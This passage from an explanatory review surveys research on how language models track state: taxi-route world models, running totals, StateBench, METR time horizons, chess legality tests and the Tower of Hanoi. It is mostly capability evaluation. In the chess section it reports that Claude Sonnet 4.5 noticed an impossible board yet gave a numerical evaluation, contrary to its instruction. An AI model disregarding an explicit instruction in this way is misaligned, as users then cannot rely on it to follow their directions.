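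| Pairs that pass the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% | 35% |

The first result strongly supports their explanation, because the edit left the model's parameters unchanged and so can't have taught it any streets. But more than a quarter of detour rides and nearly a third of the compression pairs still failed. The added signal may have been too weak to overcome the noise on difficult rides, or these failures may have other causes, such as poor planning.

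The repair also relied on outside help, because the researchers worked out the correct position by following the taxi on the real map and then gave it to the model. This shows that the model can use a clear position when it has one, but without help it still has to produce one itself.

### Data, width and training time

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other taxi models. These included two narrow models from Teoh and colleagues, who had found that adding depth helped more than adding width on this task. In the table, an intersection counts as readable if the method identified it correctly at least 90% of the time.

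| Training routes | Layers and width | Training tokens | Readable intersections | Rides without an illegal turn | Successful detour rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy shortest | 48 × 1,600 | 8.4 billion | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 4.7 billion | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | 48 × 384 | 28.4 billion | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, extra training goal | 48 × 384 | 28.4 billion | 99.9% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

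The first two models have the same design, but only the one trained on random walks has a faithful map. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because the noisy-route model processed nearly twice as many tokens. But it went through a smaller set of routes five times, so the comparison doesn't show whether the random-walk model did better because its routes were more varied or because it saw more different ones. Either way, 1.5 billion parameters were not enough to make up for unsuitable data.

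The noisy-route model contains some information about the taxi's position, since the probe that Vafa and colleagues trained on its last layer was right 92% of the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues edited the position, the model usually didn't respond as if the taxi had moved. A probe can therefore be accurate even when the model makes little use of the information the probe reads.

The third model in the table performs better than the second with about one seventeenth of the parameters, but it also had six times as much training, so the comparison doesn't show that narrow models are better. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training may explain part of the difference. Their training run with the narrow design suggests that it could explain all of it. After about 3 billion tokens, 87% of the narrow model's rides had no illegal turn and 60% of its detour rides succeeded,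 slightly less than the wide model achieved after 4.7 billion. The narrow model reached 95% and 77% only after about 20 billion.

The same run shows that the model learned the rule well before it could track the state reliably. After 10,000 of the 300,000 training updates, its internal values gave the exact set of legal turns for 99% of intersections, yet more than half of its test rides still contained an illegal turn. Further training eliminated most of these errors with no added parameters.

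The wide model had more room to keep intersection patterns apart, which could reduce errors if overlap causes them, but it hardly used that room. Its patterns mostly occupied 244 of 1,600 dimensions, compared with 210 of 384 in the narrow model, and the typical angle between closest neighbours was 48° in the wide model and 47° in the narrow one. Longer training might have spread the wide model's patterns further apart, because the angles in the narrow model grew as it trained.

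The two narrow models in the table had equal amounts of training, so comparing them is fairer. The last one also learned to predict its own next internal state, a method from Teoh and colleagues. Its strongest signal was for a wrong intersection on 0.24% of moves, compared with 0.56% for the other narrow model, and its record of where streets lead was more accurate.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) also tested general language models. They gave the models clues about where three people were sitting, let them reason in writing, and asked whether further statements were possible. Distinction recall was 23% for the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 57% for the one with 70 billion, but compression rose only from 18% to 25%. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed only 21% of the compression tests. These models are old and the test used only 100 samples, but greater size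 seems to have helped the Llama models tell situations apart more than it helped them recognize that two descriptions led to the same situation.

### What each side can still maintain

Vafa and colleagues were right about the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues found no faithful map in either, and both models failed almost every detour test. Vafa and colleagues can also defend their verdict on the random-walk model as a statement about behaviour. By their definition, a model has recovered the map only if it allows exactly the legal routes. This one doesn't, and an accurate map in layer 18 doesn't help a passenger when the model outputs an illegal turn.

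Their explanation for that model's failures is much harder to defend. They attributed its trouble with detours to an incoherent map, but the map is largely intact, and most of the illegal turns on ordinary test rides disappear when the position is clear. A developer would have to teach the streets to a model that lacked the map, but a model that loses track of its position on long rides might need only more training on long rides, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest.

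It is uncertain how far this result extends beyond Manhattan. The city has a few thousand intersections, the streets never change, and a given turn always leads to the same place. The random-walk data contained nearly half a million tokens for every street, so the model could learn each connection separately and give each intersection its own pattern. Chess has too many positions for that. The researchers also didn't test the model on a second city, or on Manhattan after a street had closed. Beckmann and colleagues limit their claim to worlds with a finite number of states and predictable transitions, and leave open what more complicated worlds would require.

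## How state tracking changes with model size

The taxi models each learned a single city, and their training explained most of the differences between them. Chatbots learn from general text and are then tested on tracking problems they weren't specifically trained on. The best evidence of how size affects them comes from testing models of different sizes from the same family on the same problem, because a developer usually trains these models in similar ways. But the larger models in a family tend to be both deeper and wider, so even this comparison seldom shows whether depth or width helped.

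### Early tests with boxes and trades

The seven-box test described earlier comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster. They found that GPT-3.5 models could keep track of the boxes, while GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a smaller Google model, could not. They noted that GPT-3.5 had trained on large amounts of program code, so training data was a possible explanation, as well as size.

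Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, gave a simpler version of the test to three families of small models. In the GPT-2 family (117 million to 1.5 billion parameters), larger models were more accurate, and accuracy fell as the number of boxes and moves grew. In another task, the text described a path through an abstract machine, naming the new state after every action, and the model had to supply the final state. The models did this perfectly when there were few states and a long history. In those cases the same action from the same state has usually appeared earlier in the text, so a model can copy the result. The researchers also found that, inside the models, information about the last action didn't reach the point where the model gave its answer, and they concluded that the models were mostly matching patterns. Larger models weren't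 always more accurate across families. A 33-million-parameter model trained only on simple stories did worse than a 14-million-parameter model from another family.

Rezaee and colleagues tested larger models, though none newer than 2024. In their test with three people trading objects, GPT-3.5 faltered after a single trade. The next table shows how often other models answered correctly. Guessing would score about 33%, and each score comes from only 50 stories, so differences of ten points may be due to chance.

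| Model | Told to reason in writing | 1 trade | 2 trades | 3 trades | 5 trades | 10 trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | no | 50% | 44% | 32% | 28% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | 66% | 36% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | no | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | 100% | 72% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | no | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without written reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 tracked roughly one more trade than the 8-billion-parameter version. With written reasoning, the larger model stayed well above guessing for all ten trades, but the smaller one was still close to guessing from the second trade on. Writing down updates helps only if a model is already fairly reliable at making each one, and the extra parameters seem to have improved that reliability.

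GPT-4o apparently wrote out the steps even when it wasn't asked to reason. The length of its answers still rose with the number of updates, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.91 when it was asked. Its scores therefore don't prove that a large enough model can track state without writing out the steps.

The kind of update made as much difference as the size of the model. In a second task, switches turned the lights in three rooms on or off. Only the last relevant press counted, which makes this an overwrite problem in the four levels described earlier. Llama 3 70B, with no instruction to reason, was right 92% of the time after three presses, compared with 38% after three trades. Guessing is easier with only two possible answers, but not by enough to explain this gap. In a third task, people stood in a line, and models did better when each person moved by a given number of places than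 when two people swapped. Their written answers show that they did so by gathering all of one person's moves and adding them up in any order, as in 5 + 3 − 2, which is impossible with swaps.

### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how long models of different sizes can carry out a task correctly when they need no knowledge or plan of their own. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and reports the result. With the values in the paper's sample prompt, the words "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) should produce the totals 88, 57, −7 and −39.

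The previous total is already in the text, so each turn requires only one update. Having too few layers therefore can't explain any decline over a long conversation.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, telling them to answer directly. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. By the horizon formula, a model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would reach turn 69 before that chance fell to 50%. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

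Larger models lasted longer in both families, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a formula to the trend because they had at most four sizes per family. A test of the first turn alone would have missed nearly all of the gains, since models with 8 and 32 billion parameters look equally good on that turn. The results are good evidence for a modest form of the view that size will be enough, namely that the error rate per step falls as models grow, even on a task that a small model can interpret correctly.

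It is less clear what the larger models do better. When the models only had to look up a word's number or add two numbers, they were nearly perfect over long runs. When they received numbers directly and added each to their own running total, accuracy slowly declined, and the full task was harder still. So the errors come mainly from maintaining a state while doing something else. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain several internal circuits for the same job, which average out one another's errors. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many answers from Gemma3 12B, but it helped only slightly. This result counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because voting on finished answers only roughly imitates redundancy inside a network.

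Part of the size effect may also come from how well models follow instructions. About a tenth of the answers broke the required format and were counted as errors, and smaller models broke it more often. Qwen3-8B did so most often because it tried to write out the whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the space reserved for the answer, although the test forbade written reasoning.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

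Accuracy per turn fell as the conversations went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't simply an early error being carried forward. Two likely causes are that the model has trouble with long text of any kind, or that its own earlier mistakes make it less accurate.

To separate these, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a set containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

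When the whole history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 improved steadily with model size. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and the largest Qwen3, were almost perfect, so increasing size had largely solved the problem with long text, at least up to 100 turns.

Accuracy fell as the number of mistakes in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It also affected the very large models, and it tended to become stronger with model size.

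Their explanation resembles the argument that training rewards plausible text, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their input, which helps them learn from worked examples but also makes them more prone to continuing a pattern of their own mistakes. If this is right, a larger model makes its first mistake later but doesn't recover from it any better.

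The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards success may weaken the models' tendency to continue whatever came before, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason anew each time. The reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which would also explain why wrong ones didn't lower accuracy.

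Other remedies were less successful:

- Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not cure self-conditioning, even when the history contained complete reasoning for each turn.
- Telling models to check the previous total first helped the Gemma3 models for a while, until the checks used up the room for text. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
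- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably. But it works only because the latest total is all the state there is. In a chess game or a long negotiation, the deleted turns might contain something the model still needs.

Self-conditioning may also affect practical work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts on three tests for AI agents and judged that something like it was involved in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (a text-based household game), 33% in WebShop (an online shopping task), and 20% in GAIA (a set of research questions). These figures are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying itself or may have had a wrong belief from the beginning that caused every instance.

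### How many steps fit into one answer

In the experiments so far, the model reported its total after every word. Sinha and colleagues also gave models the whole list at once and asked only for the final sum. They measured the longest list that a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Written reasoning | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 | no | 6 or fewer |
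| DeepSeek R1 | yes | more than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 2,176 |

The scores date from 2025, and all of these companies have released stronger models since, but the comparisons within the table are still informative. Kimi K2 has 38 times as many parameters as Gemma3-27B, yet neither could add more than six numbers without written reasoning. DeepSeek R1 is a version of DeepSeek V3 trained to reason in writing, so it has the same layers, but it could add more than 100 numbers, while V3 couldn't add four.

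A shortage of layers doesn't explain the poor results without reasoning, because adding a list of numbers is in TC0, the class of problems that a fixed number of layers can handle at any length. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that training could in principle teach models to add such lists, so they also tested the models on multiplying a chain of two-by-two matrices (tables of numbers), where order matters. Without written reasoning, the models failed on a chain of two. But multiplying two such matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, so the failure may show only that the models can't do that much arithmetic at once.

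Larger models still did better when they could reason, so size and reasoning can both be part of the explanation. All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models could handle two words per turn once they wrote out their steps, but with ten words per turn, the larger models again stayed accurate for longer. Similarly, in the trading test, written reasoning helped Llama 3 70B far more than Llama 3 8B.

### Four matched versions of one problem

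A running total involves only one kind of update. *StateBench*, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, covers all four levels with problems that match line by line. Petty and colleagues first generate a problem at the hardest level, where some lines set a variable to a new constant and others swap two variables using a temporary one. They then rewrite the lines to make the easier versions. The next table shows the versions of a single swap, starting from a = 5, b = 9 and a temporary variable t = 0, with values that wrap around at 100.

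| Level | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | t = a; a = b; b = t | a = 9, b = 5 |
| Increment | t = t + 5; a = a + 4; b = b + 96 | a = 9, b = 5 |
| Overwrite | t = 5; a = 9; b = 5 | a = 9, b = 5 |
| Write once | t = 0; a = 5; b = 9 | a = 5, b = 9 |

After each line, each variable has the same value in the swap, increment and overwrite versions. The versions differ only in how much of the earlier text a reader needs to work out a value, from a single line in the overwrite version to the history of several variables in the swap version. If a model does well on one version and badly on another, the length of the problem and the number of variables can't explain the difference.

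Petty and colleagues first trained 275-million-parameter models from scratch on these problems. The training problems had between 8 and 256 assignments, and the test problems had up to 64,000. The transformers never fully learned the swap problems, but they did learn the write-once and overwrite problems at the training lengths. Transformers that received information about each token's position stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the accuracy of those without it fell as soon as problems exceeded that length.

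Recurrent networks of the same size learned the swap problems at the training lengths and solved the three easier kinds at every length tested, so 275 million parameters are enough to store these update rules. If a larger transformer succeeded where this one failed, its extra size would be compensating for a difficulty caused by its design or by how it learns, as when the larger chess transformers of Walker and Lyons caught up with recurrent networks.

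The next test used models trained on general text, with no special practice. The largest were two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One is a transformer, and the other also contains recurrent layers. Petty and colleagues also tested smaller models, down to 275 million parameters. Each model chose among five possible final states, so guessing gives 20%. For each model, they recorded the score on the wording of the problem on which it did best.

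All the models except the 275-million-parameter transformer did well on write-once problems. That model fell to chance accuracy on texts longer than those in its main training. On overwrite problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90% accuracy, and their accuracy fell as texts got longer, even within the range of lengths they had trained on. On swap problems, every model was at chance at every length, so increasing size from 275 million to 7 billion parameters brought no visible gain.

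The shortest problems have about ten assignments. By the formula given earlier, merging ten updates takes 21 layers, and even the original OLMo 7B has 32. A lack of layers therefore probably doesn't explain why the models fail on the shortest problems, although a language model also needs some of its layers to read the text. More likely, the models never learned how to combine swaps because little in their training text required it.

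### The same problem in a different wording

StateBench presents each problem in six formats: program code, spreadsheet instructions, cubes being painted, people moving between rooms, coloured lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay. The last format imitates RULER, a well-known test of how models handle long texts.

Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems about magic numbers but close to guessing on the same problems about spreadsheet cells. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer sequences in the magic-number version than in the spreadsheet version. A model that fails only on the spreadsheet version may have trouble recognizing that "Enter 8 in cell A1" is an update, or finding the right cell when asked about it. It probably hasn't lost track of the state, because the update rule is the same in both versions.

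The effect of model size is hard to judge from a single wording of the task. Small models appear to do as well as large ones at the easiest level when the task is about magic numbers, but they appear unable to track state at all when it is about spreadsheet cells. If larger models do better on the spreadsheet version, the improvement could come entirely from reading the task better rather than from tracking state better.

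### Frontier models on long problems

Petty and colleagues also tested four leading models from autumn 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models had to write out the final state, so chance accuracy was close to zero. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems. On increment and swap problems, they did worse as the text got longer and fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

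The median swap problem has 49 assignments and about 1,250 tokens. At that rate, 10,000 tokens contain about 400 assignments and 64,000 tokens about 2,500. Both are far more than the two or three trades on which Llama 3 70B failed. The same models did well on overwrite problems with just as many assignments, so the amount of text alone can't explain their failures.

Petty and colleagues don't report several conditions that affect how much the result reveals about the models. They describe the models as reasoning models but don't give their sizes or reasoning budget, or say whether they could run code. The models probably couldn't run code. If they could, failure would be surprising, because a few lines of code solve such problems exactly. If they reasoned in writing, a limit on answer length could have stopped them before the end, since writing one short line for each of the 2,500 updates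 takes tens of thousands of tokens.

A model can track state very well and still score near zero. Suppose a model gets 99.8% of updates right and never corrects its mistakes. It would solve about 45% of problems with 400 updates, but fewer than 1% of those with 2,500. The collapse therefore shows that whatever method these models use isn't reliable enough, or can't run long enough, for thousands of updates in a row. It doesn't show that they have no method for swaps, though the 7-billion-parameter models' results at every length suggest that those models have none.

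The 2025 scores on running totals support this reading. Those lists are increment problems too, and GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. The newer GPT-6 models are probably no worse at adding. But StateBench requires the final value of up to 16 variables plus a temporary one, in texts that may contain irrelevant material, and the two studies may have allowed different amounts of reasoning. A horizon measured on one task is a poor guide to the horizon on another, even when both are at the same level of difficulty.

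### Why new models are a poor test of size

The failures on StateBench contrast with rapid progress on practical work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon* in human working time, whereas the horizon length used so far counts steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than they do.

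Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The horizon for OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities of public models are still growing fast and getting harder to measure.

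METR's agents have tools, which helps explain how a model can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person hours and still lose track of a few thousand swaps. An agent repairing a program can reopen a file to see what it now contains and run the program to find out whether the repair worked. Much of the state is in the files, where the computer updates it exactly. A model on StateBench has to produce every update itself and gets no sign when it has made a mistake.

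METR's results also don't fit the simple formula in which every step carries the same small risk. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If mistakes occurred at random at a constant rate, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Success depended largely on what the task required, so a longer time horizon partly reflects new abilities, not just fewer mistakes per step.

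That makes it hard to attribute the trend to size. Kwa and colleagues attributed the gains mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. More parameters could contribute to all of these, but so could better training at the same size. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, to reinforcement learning. The models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. If parameters alone were driving progress, the gains probably wouldn't depend so much on whether an answer can be checked.

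The trend seems solid, although the individual figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 were at least eight hours long, and people had been timed on only five of those. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

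The same problem affects any comparison between an old chatbot and a new one. Accuracy after ten trades rose from 38% with GPT-3.5 to 100% with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o also wrote out its steps without being asked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't plot those models' accuracy against parameter count.

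## Rule-breaking in games, puzzles and instructions

A language model can make an illegal chess move because it has lost track of the position, because it has not learned the rule, or because it has learned the rule but fails to apply it. Only the first is a failure of state tracking. Tests that supply the board, the legal moves or both help separate these causes, because a model does not have to track a position that is written in its prompt.

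### With and without the board

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) asked general language models for a move in 1,000 positions taken from games between models. One version of the prompt showed the board in FEN, a one-line code that lists the pieces row by row and uses digits for runs of empty squares. A "blindfold" version of the same positions gave only the moves played so far, as a conversation that averaged 47 turns. Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with a list of the legal moves. The table shows how often each model failed to give a legal move. The last four models were specially trained to reason in writing.

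| Model | Moves only | Board | Board and list of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 28% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 32% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | 36% | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55% | 18% | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Thinking | 56% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 15% | 0.6% |
| o3 | 13% | 2% | 0.4% |

The reasoning models did much better when they were shown the board, so losing track of it probably caused most of their illegal moves in the blindfold version. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek R1 and Doubao were trying to rebuild the board move by move, which was especially hard in conversations of more than 90 turns. Some of these failures may instead have come from the test's limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, since a model that replays a long game in writing could run out of room before it chooses a move.

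Showing the board did not help the other four models, and two of them did clearly worse with it, so remembering the position was probably not their main problem. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, as if guessing. A list of moves looks like the game records in a model's training data and may make a plausible next move easier to predict than a line of FEN does. If so, these models relied on a shortcut in the blindfold version and couldn't use the board well when they had it.

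Asking a model for the board position tests for lost state more directly. In Cooper's PGN-to-FEN benchmark, which Walker and Lyons describe, a language model receives the moves of a game and must give the final position. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, score such an answer by comparing the legal moves in the predicted position with those in the real one. A misplaced pawn that hardly affects play therefore lowers the score less than a missing queen. They found that models had trouble keeping a coherent position over long sequences.

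### Illegal moves with the board in view

Even with the board in the prompt, six of the eight models in the table failed at least 14% of the time to give a legal move. To find out why, Liu and colleagues showed models a board, named a square, and asked which piece stood there and what legal moves it had. In some of the 200 questions, the square was empty or held a piece belonging to the player whose turn it wasn't, so the right answer was "no legal moves".

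| Model | Named the piece correctly | Listed moves that were legal | Legal moves that it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 89% | 92% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 99% | 98% |

GPT-4.1 almost always identified the piece correctly, yet about one in ten of the moves it listed was illegal. It may have misread other squares, such as one blocking the piece's path, or failed to apply the rule. DeepSeek R1 made almost no errors here, but it failed to give a legal move 18% of the time when it could choose freely. It could evidently apply the rules for how pieces move, so the most likely explanations are that it didn't always check its chosen move or that it ran out of tokens.

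*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* also gave models the board every time, but varied how familiar the position was. The first 500 positions were openings that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another 500 came from playing ten random moves for each side. For the last 500, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random. The next table gives the share of moves that were illegal for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

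| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Pieces placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Forgetting earlier moves can't explain this pattern, because the models didn't need to remember any. The rules are also the same in all three columns. The study therefore treats the rise in illegal moves as its strongest evidence that models rely on familiar patterns instead of general rules.

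The random positions may also be harder in other ways. In one example, White's king was in check, which ruled out most otherwise legal moves. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning both chose moves that left the king in check, and GPT-4o tried to move a pawn from b7 to g7, which no pawn can do. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 identified the check and found a legal but losing move. The study acknowledges that unfamiliar positions also differed in material and layout, and suggests a fairer comparison between common and rare positions with the same material and number of legal moves.

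Newer GPT models made illegal moves less often. Over all the positions, the share fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 41% for GPT-4o and 34% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but in random positions it was still at least 70% for all three. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's illegal moves in every kind of position, but it took from about 3,400 tokens for an opening to 17,000 for a random position. Without the sizes of these models, we can't tell how much size contributed to the trend.

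Comparing different games is less informative. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that illegal moves became more common from tic-tac-toe to Connect Four to chess. Chess has both a larger state and more complicated rules, so either could explain the increase.

A simpler check is whether a model detects an impossible board. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models 500 illegal positions, including boards with two white kings or no black king, and told them to report the problem instead of evaluating the position. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a violation but gave a numerical evaluation anyway, contrary to the instruction.

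### What chess training adds

Suitable training can make up for a very large difference in model size, at least in chess positions from ordinary games. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on conversations about chess and games from their own platform, then used reinforcement learning with a chess engine judging its moves. When the prompt gave the board but no list of legal moves, the share of answers without a legal move fell from 90% to 12%. Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters, had a rate of 36% without this chess training. Liu and colleagues caution that the small model may still depend partly on memorization.

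Queen, a model from Princeton University, relies largely on a second network to read the board. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built Queen by connecting a language model with 3 billion parameters to Leela, a chess network with 240 million. Leela processes the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. Extra attention layers let the language model use Leela's internal values while it writes.

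The researchers first trained these connecting layers and new tokens for pieces and squares, leaving both networks unchanged. The training questions were about a position or the position one to eight moves later. The next table shows accuracy on new questions.

| Question | Position shown | After further moves |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the pieces? | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| What can the pieces do? | 98.97% | 96.07% |

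The system could track the board almost perfectly over a few moves, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from applying the rules. The comparison isn't exact, because a question about every possible capture depends on more squares than a question about one piece. Like DeepSeek R1, Queen didn't always apply what it had learned. Its early versions recommended some illegal moves in free-form explanations of a position, even though the system had learned to list legal moves with about 99% accuracy.

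After seven more rounds of training, in which a chess engine helped to filter out bad and illegal moves, Queen reached an estimated rating of 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster on the chess website Lichess. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. A player who often chose illegal moves would struggle to reach these ratings, so the older illegal-move rates may not reflect how often these models break the rules.

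Bhaskar and colleagues also tested an early version without Leela. They gave the language model a written list of every piece and its square, which contains the same information as the FEN code, and kept the rest of the training the same. This version lost every game. Its first move avoided a serious mistake in 10% of tactical puzzles, compared with 74% for the version with Leela.

So a complete and correct description of the board was not enough for a model of this size. But Leela plays at a nearly superhuman level by itself, and its internal values contain information about legal moves and promising continuations, not just the location of the pieces. Removing it took away chess skill as well as information about the board, and the experiment can't show which loss mattered more.

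### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models to write out complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time with five disks but failed with ten. Giving the models a correct algorithm in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that finding a method was not the main obstacle.

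Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that models lost marks on the test for things unrelated to their reasoning. A full solution for many disks can exceed the limit on answer length, and models sometimes stopped early and said that the pattern continued. Some versions of the paper's river-crossing puzzle had no solution.

The river problem doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which is solvable with any number of disks. The objection about length is stronger for large towers than for the size at which Claude began to fail. At roughly ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens if the model writes it once. Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks, Claude often made its first mistake at around move 100, long before the end.

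A small, steady error rate could produce this sudden collapse without a sudden loss of ability, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. By the horizon formula, a model that gets 99.5% of moves right and never corrects a mistake would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven and less than 1% with ten. The result doesn't show whether an illegal move came from losing track of the disks or from misapplying the algorithm, because the model had to track the disks and apply the algorithm while writing the list.

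### A number that nobody stored

In a number-guessing game, the model may never have had a secret number to keep track of. When Mozer and colleagues played one with Gemini 3, the fast version answered "lower" to 60 and 41 and then "higher" to 70, contradicting its earlier answers.

The model could have avoided this without a secret number by choosing each reply to agree with the earlier ones, as Mozer and colleagues point out. After the first two replies, only the numbers from 1 to 40 were left, so "lower" was the only possible answer to 70. The model could have worked this out from the text by finding the lowest guess it had answered with "lower" and comparing 70 with it. That requires no chain of updates, so a shortage of layers is an unlikely explanation.

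The thinking version did have a number, 42, but rejected the correct guess. Mozer and colleagues say that the number was still in the model's input, which would make the mistake a failure to apply the rule. Some systems delete earlier reasoning between turns, as the software for the Qwen3 models did in the running-total test. In such a system, the number would have been deleted, and the same mistake would be a case of lost state.

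Hangman is harder to improvise, because the model has to choose a secret word and say where each guessed letter occurs. If it never stores a word, it can still give answers that agree with the letters revealed so far, but it may eventually reach a pattern that no English word fits. Mozer and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Baldelli and colleagues that analyses the general problem of keeping a hidden state consistent over several turns. A larger model might be better at choosing answers that leave some word possible, but it would still have no secret word to track.

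Success at number guessing is also weak evidence of progress, because the example dates from around 2020 and, as Mozer and colleagues note, some models may have been trained on this failure.

Both Gemini versions did obey one rule throughout, the user's instruction to reply only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". That rule requires the same thing on every turn, whereas which of the three replies is correct depends on what came before.

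### Rules that stay the same

Models also break instructions that never change, and theories of state tracking don't explain those failures. *LLM CHESS* provides many examples. On each turn, a model must reply with a command to request the board, request the legal moves or make a move. Each turn starts a new conversation with no record of the game, so the model has almost nothing to remember. A model loses if it repeatedly gives invalid replies or takes too many steps without moving.

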